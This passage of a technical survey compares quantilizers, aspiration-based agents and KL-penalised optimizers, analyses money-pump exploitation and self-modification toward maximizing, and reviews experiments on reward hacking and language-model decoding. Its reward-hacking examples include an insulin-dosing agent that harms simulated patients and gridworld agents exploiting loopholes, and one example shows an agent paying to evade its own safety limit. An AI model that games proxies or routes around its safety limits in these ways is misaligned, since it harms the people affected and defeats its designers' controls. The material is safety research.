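Another approach replaces the cut with a target for the average result. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that receives an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for one or more expected totals. A request for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each is an aspiration with several measures. The agent doesn't try to maximize any of them.

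For a single measure with an exact target, the agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a situation where the remaining total can be anything from 0 to 4, or to one where it can be anything from 6 to 10. The expected total after this action can then be anything from 3 to 7. A target of 5 is halfway along that range, so the agent aims for the halfway point of whichever range it reaches, which is 2 in the first situation and 8 in the second. These average to the target of 5. The agent lowers its target after bad luck, unlike an agent with a fixed threshold.

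When an action can't meet the target by itself, the agent balances it with another. With a target of 7 on the broker's ten trades, it might select trade C, which scores 3, and balance it with trade J, which scores 10. It then takes C with probability 3/7 and J with probability 4/7. The agent carries the target for the action it takes into the next step. With several measures, the targets become sets, which the agent shifts and shrinks to keep them achievable.

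Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the original aspiration if the model of the environment is correct and no state can recur. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, not counting the search for suitable reference policies, whose running time they estimated only by experiment. The time per step does not depend on the number of states.

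The agent is not a quantilizer, even if it is instructed to achieve at least a certain total. As the targets shrink, they may exclude the highest achievable values, so the agent can avoid maximizing where an ordinary satisficer, an agent that accepts any good-enough result, might still maximize. Dima and colleagues note that a different rule for passing targets on would reproduce quantilizing behaviour, but only for a single measure.

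Many policies can meet the same aspiration, so the designer can choose among them for safety. The paper suggests favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, measured by KL divergence, or that keep the agent out of positions from which it could make the environment very unpredictable. It recommends choosing actions at random with a bias towards safer ones, rather than minimizing such criteria outright. A designer can also include the probability of a known disaster as one of the measures and set an upper limit on it.

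None of this bounds a cost that nobody has identified. An agent that always balances C with J takes J 5.7 times as often as the broker does, although its average score is only 7. By Taylor's optimality theorem, the smallest possible multiplier for an average of 7 is 1.43, which the quantilizer that picks evenly among the top seven trades achieves. That quantilizer still takes the damaging trade J one time in seven. A designer who suspects that the highest score is an error could have the agent balance C with H instead. The agent would then never take J, but its multiplier would be 8.

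## Whether these agents can be exploited over time

An agent that abandons its plans may lose money to anyone who can predict when it will do so. Philosophers study this danger through money pumps, which are series of offers that are each acceptable by the agent's own standards but together are certain to leave it worse off.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor whose preferences among three contracts are cyclic. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. A dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges the professor holds the original contract again and has lost $60.

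Soft optimizers don't have circular preferences, but some of them change their ranking of plans as time passes. A money-pump argument against them would run as follows:

1. The agent is dynamically inconsistent.
2. It will therefore pay to change its plan, and later pay again to change it back.
3. Anyone who makes these offers can drain it.
4. The agent is therefore defective, or it will rewrite itself as something that nobody can drain, presumably a maximizer.

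There seems to be no published version for quantilizers. This one adapts the general form, and its numerical examples are not from the literature.

Only some soft optimizers are dynamically inconsistent. These include a whole-plan quantilizer that recalculates with the same q and an agent that keeps renewing a KL budget. A whole-plan quantilizer is consistent if it stores its plan or tracks its density ratio. A per-step quantilizer that foresees its own cuts and a KL-penalised optimizer with a constant β are also consistent. These consistent agents can still lose money, but not because of dynamic inconsistency.

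### What a quantilizer would pay for

A bare quantilizer is a rule for picking from a list of options ranked by expected score. It includes no preferences between ways of randomizing, so it doesn't determine how much a binding plan is worth. Suppose someone offers, for a fee, to hold the agent to its plan. If the trusted source would accept one time in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer accepts at most one time in a hundred, however useful the service is.

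"Willing to pay" has a meaning only once a designer supplies an objective that compares whole policies. Kosoy's objective, expected proxy utility minus η times the largest density ratio, works if the ratio is taken over complete runs.

Suppose a broker places two orders. Each is either aggressive, which scores 1, or cautious, which scores 0, and by default the broker is equally likely to choose either. Let η be 0.4, and let any fees be subtracted from the score. The best plan rules out placing two cautious orders and gives the other three sequences equal probability, as a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.75 would. Under this plan, the second order is equally likely to be either type if the first was aggressive, but is always aggressive if the first was cautious.

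If the agent reconsiders after the first order and applies the same objective to the remaining decision, an aggressive order is worth 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, while an even choice is worth 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1. The agent therefore departs from its plan whenever its first order was aggressive.

| Behaviour | Average score | Largest density ratio | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the broker | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
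| Keep to the best plan | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| Recalculate, having foreseen it | 1.5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Recalculate without foreseeing it | 1.67 | 2.67 | 0.6 |
| Maximize | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

An agent that foresees its recalculation compensates by choosing the first order evenly, which gives it a value of 0.7. The best plan is worth 0.8, so the agent will pay up to 0.1 to anyone who can bind it to that plan. If its first order is then aggressive, it will pay up to 0.1 to be released. If each fee is 0.05, the agent pays to be bound and, two times in three, pays again to be released.

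The agent makes both payments only because the offer of release comes as a surprise. If it had known that it would be offered release for 0.05, it would have refused to pay 0.05 for the binding. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because an agent that loses to someone who knows more is not necessarily irrational.

After the two payments, the agent's average score is 1.58, compared with 1.5 if it had refused both offers. But the agent is less cautious, since its largest density ratio rises from 2 to 2.67. By its original objective, the outcome is worth about 0.52 instead of 0.7. The agent has paid the seller for a way around its own safety limit, which may matter more to the designer than the fees.

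### A sure loss for the naive replanner

A money pump is possible if the agent doesn't foresee that it will recalculate. Suppose a coin toss comes before the agent's only decision. Under contract A, the agent chooses between 10 and 0 after heads, and between 4 and 0 after tails. Contract B pays 9.5 after heads and 3.5 after tails, whatever the agent does. The trusted source picks either option with equal probability, and its choices after heads and after tails are independent. The agent uses q = 0.5 and values a contract at the average score of its quantilized choice.

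Before the toss, contract A offers four equally likely policies with expected scores of 7, 5, 2 and 0. The top half averages 6, so the agent prefers contract B, which is worth 6.5. After the toss, only one choice remains, and the agent applies the top-half cut to that choice alone. Contract A is then worth 10 after heads and 4 after tails, half a point more than contract B in each case, so the agent now prefers contract A.

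A trader can charge the agent 0.4 to switch from A to B before the toss and 0.4 to switch back afterwards. The agent ends up with contract A and makes the same choice it would have made without trading, but it is worse off by 0.8 however the coin lands.

An agent that knows it will recalculate avoids this pump. It expects to take 10 or 4, so it values contract A at 7 from the start and refuses the first exchange. An agent that tracks its density ratio also values the contract at 7, because a coin toss uses up none of its allowance. A whole-plan quantilizer that stores its policy buys contract B but then keeps it. It averages 6.1 after the fee, which is more than the 6 it expected from contract A.

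The loss is also limited, because this agent's preference reverses only once, when the coin lands, whereas the dean can take the professor through the same cycle indefinitely. To take all the agent's money, the trader would need a new contract and a new coin toss every day, and the agent would have to learn nothing from the earlier ones.

A bare quantilizer, for which paying is just another option, is protected if the trusted source would hardly ever pay such fees, but this protects a whole-plan quantilizer much better than a per-step one. Suppose the source accepts one useless exchange in ten and the proxy mistakenly favours accepting. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 then accepts every exchange, just as it placed every aggressive order. If the source accepts only one in a hundred, the agent still accepts up to one in ten, so it is fully protected only when the source would never accept.

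### Paying once, in advance

Foresight also defeats the dean, since a professor who sees where the exchanges lead can stop after the first. But some money pumps work even against agents with foresight. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one in which the exploiter keeps trying after the agent refuses. In another, the exploiter asks for the payment at the beginning.

The second method can be used in the two-order example. Even if nobody will ever sell a release, the foreseeing agent pays 0.05 to be held to a plan that it could have followed for free. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but knows that, whatever it learns next, it will then like Y at least as much as X. It will pay some small fee now to avoid both the information and the choice. Because the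 agent has no choices left after paying, the proof doesn't need to assume, as some earlier proofs did, that the agent would still trust its own judgement after making a mistake.

Their paper is about people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, such as a patient who chooses an operation with a 50% success rate over either of two new ones, although exactly one of the new ones is certain to work. They don't discuss quantilizers, but Kosoy's objective leads to the same kind of preference. It evaluates a policy under the most harmful cost that the designer can't rule out, so it favours bets whose odds don't depend on that cost.

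To restate the proof with the broker's trades, suppose an agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on trade J being harmful, and would rather bet on tails than on J being harmless. The agent is about to learn whether the coin and the trade match, where heads matches harmful and tails matches harmless.

If they match, a bet on heads and a bet on harm win or lose together, so the agent values them equally. The same goes for bets on tails and harmlessness. If they don't match, a bet on harm is equivalent to a bet on tails, and a bet on harmlessness to a bet on heads. The agent must then like tails at least as much as heads, or heads at least as much as tails. In the first case, it loses its preference for heads over harm whether or not they match. In the second, it loses its preference for tails over harmlessness whether or not they match. The agent can therefore foresee that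 it is certain to lose one of its original preferences.

Caution about unknown costs can cause the reversals that money pumps require. An agent avoids the fee if it can keep to its plan without paying anyone.

### Resolute choice

An agent capable of resolute choice can keep to its plan without paying anything. A resolute professor could decide to keep the first contract and refuse the dean every time. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. Gustafsson considers six accounts of resoluteness and rejects all six as replies to the money-pump argument.

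Some of Gustafsson's objections apply to machines better than others do. He holds that if the agent follows the plan against its present preference, it chooses irrationally at that moment. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the original preferences needed replacing, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to prove. If adopting the plan removes the ability to deviate, the agent has used an option that the original problem didn't contain, and an exploiter could charge for it.

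A whole-plan quantilizer that draws a policy and stores it is resolute in this last way. But the designer removes its ability to deviate before any trader arrives, so the agent never has to pay to remove it. Gustafsson could reply that the objective is still irrational, because his argument concerns the structure of preferences, not whether the agent loses money. But the stored plan is enough for a designer who wants to know whether the agent will lose money.

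Gustafsson also considers agents that care about their past decisions as part of the outcome. He asks why a reason for adopting a plan should still count once the alternatives are no longer available, and compares letting it count to caring about sunk costs. The same objection seems to apply to an agent that tracks its density ratio, because how selective it was earlier restricts what it may do now.

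The agent has a better answer than the professor, at least when harm comes from combinations of actions. In Taylor's two games, the first number is still part of the result when the agent picks the second, and a pair of high numbers may do harm that neither would do alone. If hidden costs add up across independent games, this reason no longer applies, and the agent lowers its score without any benefit by holding back in the second game.

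A disagreement remains even when combinations matter. The 1/q limit applies to an average over all the runs an agent might have had, but under Gustafsson's principles the agent should consider only what it can still reach in its current run. For a single agent acting once, this is a real dispute about rationality. A company that deploys a thousand copies has a practical reason to enforce the limit, because the average then describes damage the copies actually do.

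### Ten bad offers

A soft optimizer can also lose money without ever reversing a decision. Suppose someone makes the agent ten separate offers of a trade that loses 1, and the proxy scores the loss correctly. The trusted source would accept each offer with probability 1/2. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.75 keeps the top 0.75 of the base probability, ranked by the proxy. This consists of 0.5 for refusing and 0.25 for accepting, so the agent refuses each offer with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and accepts with probability 1/3.

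| Agent | Average number accepted | Chance of accepting at least one | Worst-case cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 5 | 99.9% | 1 |
| Whole-plan, q = 0.75 | 4.35 | 99.9% | 1.33 |
| Per-step, q = 0.75 | 3.33 | 98.3% | 17.8 |
| Whole-plan, q = 0.056 | 1.82 | 98.3% | 17.8 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0% | 1,024 |

The per-step quantilizer almost certainly loses something, but this is not a money pump. The agent never reverses a preference or pays to undo an earlier choice, and it refuses every offer one time in 58. A KL-penalised optimizer with β = 1.44 would accept each offer with the same probability, even though its plans are consistent throughout. These losses come from deliberate randomness, so neither foresight nor resolute choice would reduce them.

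The losses from accepting these offers may be an intended result of caution. An agent that always refuses makes the sequence of ten refusals 1,024 times as likely as the trusted source does. Always refusing is plainly sensible here, but the cost bound has to allow for cases in which the highest-scoring sequence is harmful. A designer who is sure that the proxy judges these offers correctly can forbid the agent to accept them.

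Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how long the offers continue. With 100 offers, the trusted source accepts 50 on average, the whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.75 accepts 47.9, and the per-step quantilizer accepts about 33. Over a long run of offers, quantilizing the whole plan barely changes each decision, so the agent is nearly as exploitable as the source.

A single acceptance can be enough for an exploiter, for example if the offer is to hand over a password. A persistent seller then succeeds against the per-step quantilizer after three attempts on average. The outcome depends heavily on how the trusted source responds to repeated offers. If the source decides once, with equal probability, whether to accept every offer or none, both quantilizers accept with probability 1/3 however often the seller asks. Their cost multiplier is only 1.33. Records of people's answers to single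 offers, without their answers to repeated ones, would not show this difference.

### Whoever writes the menu

An adversary can also exploit a consistent agent by arranging its choices. Splitting a decision into steps makes a per-step quantilizer select more strongly, as the example with four options showed, and whoever presents the options decides how to split them.

Suppose a salesperson offers an agent 1,000 investment funds with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The trusted source would pick each fund equally often, however the list is arranged. The fund that scores 1,000 is a fraud. A 0.1-quantilizer that sees all the funds in one list picks the fraud one time in a hundred and gets an average proxy score of 950.5.

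The salesperson now sorts the funds into ten sectors, each with ten regions of ten funds, and asks the agent to choose a sector, then a region, then a fund. A per-step quantilizer that foresees its own cuts values each group at the score of its highest-scoring fund, so it buys the fraud every time. The agent scores this arrangement as an improvement and would sacrifice up to 49.5 points to have the catalogue split this way.

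An agent that expects the base distribution to make its later choices can be exploited in a different way. It values each group of funds at the group's average score, so the salesperson can hide good funds among bad ones. To sell the fund that scores 506, the salesperson puts it in a region with the nine funds just below it, so that the region averages 501.5. They fill nearly every other region with pairs that average 500.5, such as 1,000 with 1 and 999 with 2, and put the few leftover funds in another sector. The sector containing the 506 fund then averages 500.6, and no other sector averages more than 500.5. The agent picks that sector, the region and the fund with certainty, although 494 funds score higher.

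The same method works for any of the 495 highest-scoring funds. With this catalogue, the agent expects to score 500.6, so it would give up almost 450 points to get the single list back. Foresight protects it from being sold a mediocre fund, but also makes it certain to buy the one with the highest score. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) studies a related fault in generative models that pick each action by conditioning on eventual success. It describes the fault as structural, so more accurate prediction doesn't remove it.

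The arrangement of the menus doesn't affect a whole-plan quantilizer that sees the complete catalogue in advance. If the salesperson reveals each menu only after the previous choice, the agent can't rank complete plans, but it can still track its density ratio. Picking one sector with certainty uses up the whole factor of ten, so the agent has to imitate the trusted source when it chooses the region and the fund. It therefore buys the fraud at most ten times as often as the source would given the same menus. This limit holds even if the salesperson invents each menu in response to the agent's last choice, because the proof doesn't depend on what the later menus are.

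An adversary can do the same with separate tasks. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that if an agent quantilizes each day's trading separately, correlations between the days can multiply the harm. Someone who controls the schedule can create those correlations, for instance by requesting one harmless-looking part of a dangerous job each day. The agent must then track how selective it has been across all the days.

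### Would the agent rewrite itself?

Being open to exploitation doesn't prove that an agent is irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions this inference by comparing circular preferences with cases where people foresee changes in their own beliefs. Elga and Gustafsson say the inference also needs a proof that suitable preferences avoid money pumps, and answers to many standing objections.

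Writers on AI safety often make the stronger claim that theorems show any agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its behaviour can be represented as maximizing expected utility. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, no such theorem exists. Money-pump arguments reach similar conclusions only with extra assumptions about how preferences guide choices over time. Gustafsson, for example, assumes that the right choice depends only on the options still within reach, and an agent that stores its plan doesn't choose that way.

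An inconsistent agent might still have a reason to change itself. In the two-order example, the foreseeing agent's prospects are worth 0.7. They would be worth 0.8 if it could rewrite itself to keep to its plan, so its inconsistency gives it a reason to store that plan. It gives the agent no reason to abandon its caution, because becoming a maximizer would reduce its prospects to 0.4. By its own objective, the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.3 to avoid that change.

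*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* also points out that an agent that can modify itself before it learns something can never lose by learning it, because it could turn itself into an agent that ignores the information. An agent that can't modify itself may prefer not to know. Elga and Gustafsson's exploiter makes money by charging such an agent to stay ignorant, but an agent that can commit in advance has no need to pay.

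Other objectives offer less protection. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, notes that an agent content with any sufficiently high expected utility will approve of building another agent like itself, but may equally approve of building a maximizer, since it expects that result to be good enough too. A bare quantilizer ranks options by expected score alone, so it ranks building a maximizer highly. Its only safeguard against doing so is that such a step is rare under the base distribution.

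That protection weakens over a long run. In the earlier example, a 0.01-quantilizer took such a step at most once in 10,000 decisions. Over a thousand decisions, the limit on the chance of taking at least one such step rises to about 10% for both per-step and whole-plan quantilizers, and a single success may be irreversible. The two designs differ if building the maximizer takes three separate steps, each of which the source would take one time in a hundred. The whole-plan quantilizer then completes all three at most once in 10,000 opportunities, while a per-step quantilizer that predicts where the steps lead and scores the result highly completes them every time.

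## What experiments on step-level and whole-sequence methods show

Few experiments have tested quantilizers directly, and none of the studies below compares applying the same cutoff to single steps with applying it to whole plans. The closest evidence comes from experiments with video games, simulated patients and language models that compare related ways of limiting an agent or selecting its output.

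### Ranking whole demonstrations

The earliest of these tests, Carey's 2019 study, used three simulated tasks with flawed proxy scores. In the first, a car had to escape quickly from between two hills, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the designer wanted to rule out trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

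Carey ranked complete human demonstrations by their total proxy score and kept the top fraction q, so the selection applied to whole plans. Carey then trained a neural network to predict the single actions in the demonstrations that were kept. The experiments used 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01.

In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better than these maximizers. On the hopping robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but larger values of q made little difference. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the hidden effects could never be positive, as Taylor's guarantee requires. One likely reason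 for the pinball result is a shortage of data, since q = 0.01 leaves only four demonstrations for pinball, compared with about 38 for the robot.

The trained agents also differ from true whole-plan quantilizers because a network that learns single actions can start like one demonstrator and finish like another. In Taylor's two games, suppose a network learns from pairs that the 0.125-quantilizer picked, but doesn't receive the first number as input when it chooses the second. Its average total is still 1.667, but one pair in six now falls below the cutoff of 1.5, and the largest density ratio rises from 8 to 16. If pairs with both numbers above 0.875 have a hidden cost of 64, the expected cost rises from 8 to 12.25.

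The robot task departed further from the theory. Demonstrators could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the trained agent applied the average of the pushes its networks predicted. If the networks predicted a 60% chance of a forward push and a 40% chance of no push, the agent pushed forward with 60% of full force. No demonstrator could have done this, so the action's density ratio is infinite and the 1/q bound doesn't cover the task in which quantilization worked best. The experiment supports filtering demonstrations by their total score but doesn't test the bound.

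### Limits on actions and limits on states

Laidlaw and colleagues tested another of the theory's claims, that limits on single actions can miss harm that builds up over time. They trained agents on flawed proxies in five environments and penalized divergence from a reference policy in either action probabilities or state-visit distributions, trying both KL and χ² divergence. In most of these environments nobody can calculate state-visit distributions exactly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimated the divergence from its output.

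The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best divergence and the best penalty weight of each type. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-visit penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
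| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language-model training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |

The glucose task, which uses the diabetes simulator mentioned earlier, shows the difference most clearly. The true reward measures the patients' health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent saves money by giving slightly smaller doses. Each small reduction adds little to an action penalty, but together they push glucose to unhealthy levels that are rare under the base policy, which increases a state-visit penalty.

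In this task, the agent trained with an action penalty did not improve on the base policy at any penalty weight. With a state-visit penalty, the agent closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In traffic control, however, the action penalty closed 73% of the gap and the state-visit penalty closed 84%.

Results also depend on whether the designer counts visits to states alone or to state-action pairs. Counting state-action pairs gave the best traffic result. Counting states alone did worse than the action penalty under χ² divergence, and its results varied enormously from run to run under KL divergence. Penalties on visits and on actions are equivalent in language-model training, so only the other four of the five environments can show a difference between them.

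Choosing the best weight after seeing the results also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't make that choice. State-visit penalties still worked well over a wider range of weights. They closely resemble Kosoy's quantilal policies, which also limit state visits, but they penalize an average of the density ratios instead of capping the largest one.

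### When no penalty weight works

A state-visit penalty can also fail, as *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) shows in four small gridworlds. Each gridworld lets the agent earn proxy reward without doing the intended task. In one, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but it can flip a switch that makes each rock worth ten points.

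The experiments compared three policies in each gridworld: a safe one trained with the loophole removed, a hacking one trained on the proxy, and a good one trained on the true reward. They then tested whether any penalty for diverging from the safe policy's state visits would rank the good policy first.

An invented example shows why the answer can be no. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy score of 1 and a divergence of 0, the good policy has a score of 3 and a divergence of 4, and the hacking policy has a score of 10 and a divergence of 6. If the penalty is λ per unit of divergence, the good policy beats the safe one only if 3 − 4λ > 1, which requires λ below 0.5. It beats the hacking policy only if 3 − 4λ > 10 − 6λ, which requires λ above 3.5. No λ meets both conditions, so the good policy never has the highest penalized score.

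The next table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one weight worked. The policies either chose actions by softmax or explored at random 5% of the time and otherwise took the best-rated action.

| Gridworld | Softmax, either divergence | Mostly best-rated, √χ² | Mostly best-rated, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% | 50% |
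| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results seem to contradict those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who got their largest relative gain over action penalties in a tomato-watering gridworld of the same origin. But Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies and didn't train an agent with a penalty. Training might find a fourth policy that is better than the safe one but worse than the good one. The two studies also used different reference policies, and the results in the table depend heavily on how the policies randomize.

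Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the same divergence would not help in the invented example. A limit of 5 rules out hacking all the time, but an agent can stay within it by hacking five sixths of the time and following the safy policy for the rest. That agent scores 8.5, compared with 3 for the good policy.

A cap on the largest density ratio would be stricter if the reference policy almost never visits the states that the hack requires. If the reference policy spends one step in 10,000 in those states, a cap of 10 limits the agent to one step in 1,000. Like a quantilizer's cut, the cap would also block the good policy if that policy depends on states the reference policy seldom visits.

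Opryshko and colleagues propose an agent that forecasts how it would behave after learning from a new experience and after ignoring it, then scores both forecasts by its current standards. It discards the experience if learning from it leads to a lower score. The method doesn't measure distance from a reference. In their tests it performed about as well as training on the true reward, but it requires initial data without hacking. It also offers no protection if the agent's current standards already reward the hack, as they might in a boat-racing game with badly designed bonuses.

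### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Language models allow a more direct comparison of steps and plans. Each token is a step, a complete answer is a plan, and the model is the base distribution, with probabilities that can be computed exactly. The simplest proxy utility is the probability the model assigns to its output.

Lowering the temperature favours likely text by raising each token's probability to a power α above 1 and rescaling. Another method is to raise the probability of each complete answer to the same power. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods give different distributions.

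In their two-token example, rescaled here so the probabilities add to one, the model writes "ab" with probability 0.444 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.278 each. With α = 2, sharpening complete answers raises the probability of "ab" from 0.444 to 0.56. Lowering the temperature instead reduces it from 0.444 to 0.39, because "b" is the more likely first token even though each answer that starts with "b" is less likely than "ab".

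This is consistent with the earlier result that a KL-penalised optimizer behaves the same way whether it chooses steps or plans, because sharpening whole answers is an example of that optimizer. Raising p to the power α multiplies it by exp((α − 1) log p), which gives the KL-penalised optimum for a proxy utility of log p and β = 1/(α − 1). The step-by-step version of this optimizer gives each token a value that includes what is likely to follow, whereas lowering the temperature leaves out this future value. Karan and Du don't mention KL penalties, but their example shows what happens when a step-level agent ignores the rest of its plan.

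Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution would require summing over every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate it by drafting part of an answer, repeatedly rewriting it from a random point onwards, and accepting or rejecting each rewrite according to its probability. With α = 4, their method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

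| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |

Sharpening complete answers beat low-temperature sampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, including two tests that are not in the table. But low-temperature sampling gave 63% to 77% of the improvement on MATH500 without extra computation.

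*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same method to a newer model with 4 billion parameters and did not find the same advantage on harder problems, taken from the AIME mathematics contest. On 30 problems from 2025, sharpened answers were correct 13.75% of the time, compared with 13.33% for always taking the most likely token, the extreme form of low temperature. On 90 earlier problems, the scores were 10% and 11.11% respectively. These differences amount to about one problem at most. Sharpening changed the text more than the scores. It nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% under ordinary sampling to 13.1%, and raised the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

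Repetitive text is often highly probable, so a method that searches for probable answers can find it. This matters for quantilizers because whole-plan methods are better than step-level methods at raising the proxy score, and whether the true result also improves depends on how well the proxy tracks it at those higher scores.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many language models also choose tokens much as a quantilizer would. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, then rescales those probabilities and draws one token. This is a per-step quantilizer with q equal to that share and the token's probability as the proxy, except that it keeps the full probability of the last token included. With a share of 0.9, the largest density ratio is 1.11 for one token but can reach about 3 × 10²³ over 512 tokens. A related method,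 top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, study the effect of rescaling probabilities separately for each token. With top-k, the surviving tokens might hold 90% of the probability at one step and 30% at another. Rescaling multiplies their probabilities by 1.11 at the first step and by 3.33 at the second. If two texts are equally likely under the original model, but one passes through ten steps of the first kind and the other through ten of the second, rescaling makes the second text 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as the first.

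An exact per-step quantilizer avoids this distortion when its cuts fall between options, because the probabilities of all surviving sequences of the same length then rise by the same factor.

An earlier paper, *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), found that removing the distortion made text worse. The experiment used four models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and compared ordinary top-k and top-p with versions that keep the same tokens but rescale the probabilities of complete texts. It measured similarity to human writing with MAUVE, an automatic score where higher is better. For the largest model with a share of 0.9, the ordinary version scored 0.51 and the whole-text version 0.11. With no cut, the two versions are identical but scored 0.59 and 0.53, which gives an idea of the noise.

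The whole-text versions produced shorter and more repetitive texts. Gareev and colleagues suggest that rescaling each token separately reduces repetition, because once a model is stuck in a loop, nearly all the probability is already on the tokens that are kept. Rescaling therefore raises the probability of repetitive text less than that of varied text. They also prove that the KL divergence between the two versions can grow in proportion to the length of the text and is at most T log(1/s), where T is the maximum length and s is the smallest share of probability kept at any step. This bound has the same form as the divergence of a per-step quantilizer, n log(1/q).

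The experiment's limits include small models, approximate sampling and a lack of human judges. It also doesn't test whole-plan quantilization, because its "whole-text" versions still allow or reject text one token at a time. A whole-plan quantilizer would rank complete texts and could accept one with a few unlikely words.

### Choosing among answers, blocks and reasoning steps

Best-of-n sampling is closer to quantilization because it uses a separate score. When applied to complete answers, it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as the base model does. A system can also apply it to blocks of text by drawing n continuations, keeping the best and repeating from there. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that this blockwise selection in effect compares exponentially many complete answers, rather than only n.

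*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) bounds the KL divergence that results from choosing the best of n candidates. The bound is log n − (n − 1)/n for complete answers, and it is multiplied by the number of blocks when the choice is made block by block. Choosing the best of eight complete answers therefore has a bound of 1.2, compared with 19.3 for choosing the best of eight candidates for each of 16 blocks.

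*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) used several reward models to select blocks of 16 tokens and reported the reward on the lowest-scoring objective. As the number of candidates per block rose from 2 to 16, that reward rose from 0.68 to 1.27 and the limit on KL divergence rose from 2.9 to 27.7. These limits correspond to about 15 blocks per answer, so the largest possible density ratio would rise from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁸, though the actual ratios may be much smaller.

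Selecting complete answers has the opposite problem. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses rewards that add up over a sequence. Nearly all long sequences have close to the average reward per symbol, so best-of-n needs exponentially many complete sequences to find one with a much higher reward per symbol. Selection by block, like the per-step selection discussed earlier, may be the only practical way to get a large gain.

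Whether that gain is real depends on the scorer, and unfinished answers are difficult to score. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the two approaches on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter language model and a matching process reward model, which estimates after each reasoning step whether the solution is on track.

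| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete answers, by final score | 72.7% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial answers | 71.9% |
| Any of 8 complete answers correct | 79.8% |

Stepwise selection used more compute than choosing the best of eight complete answers and was slightly less accurate. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help. The scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of an answer, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. A stepwise method relies on these unreliable early scores, whereas best-of-eight can use the final score. Over a ten-step solution, choosing the best of 20 candidates at each step could make some answers up to 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, times as likely as under the base model. Best-of-eight can make an answer at most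 8 times as likely. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model and scorer, so a better scorer could change the result.

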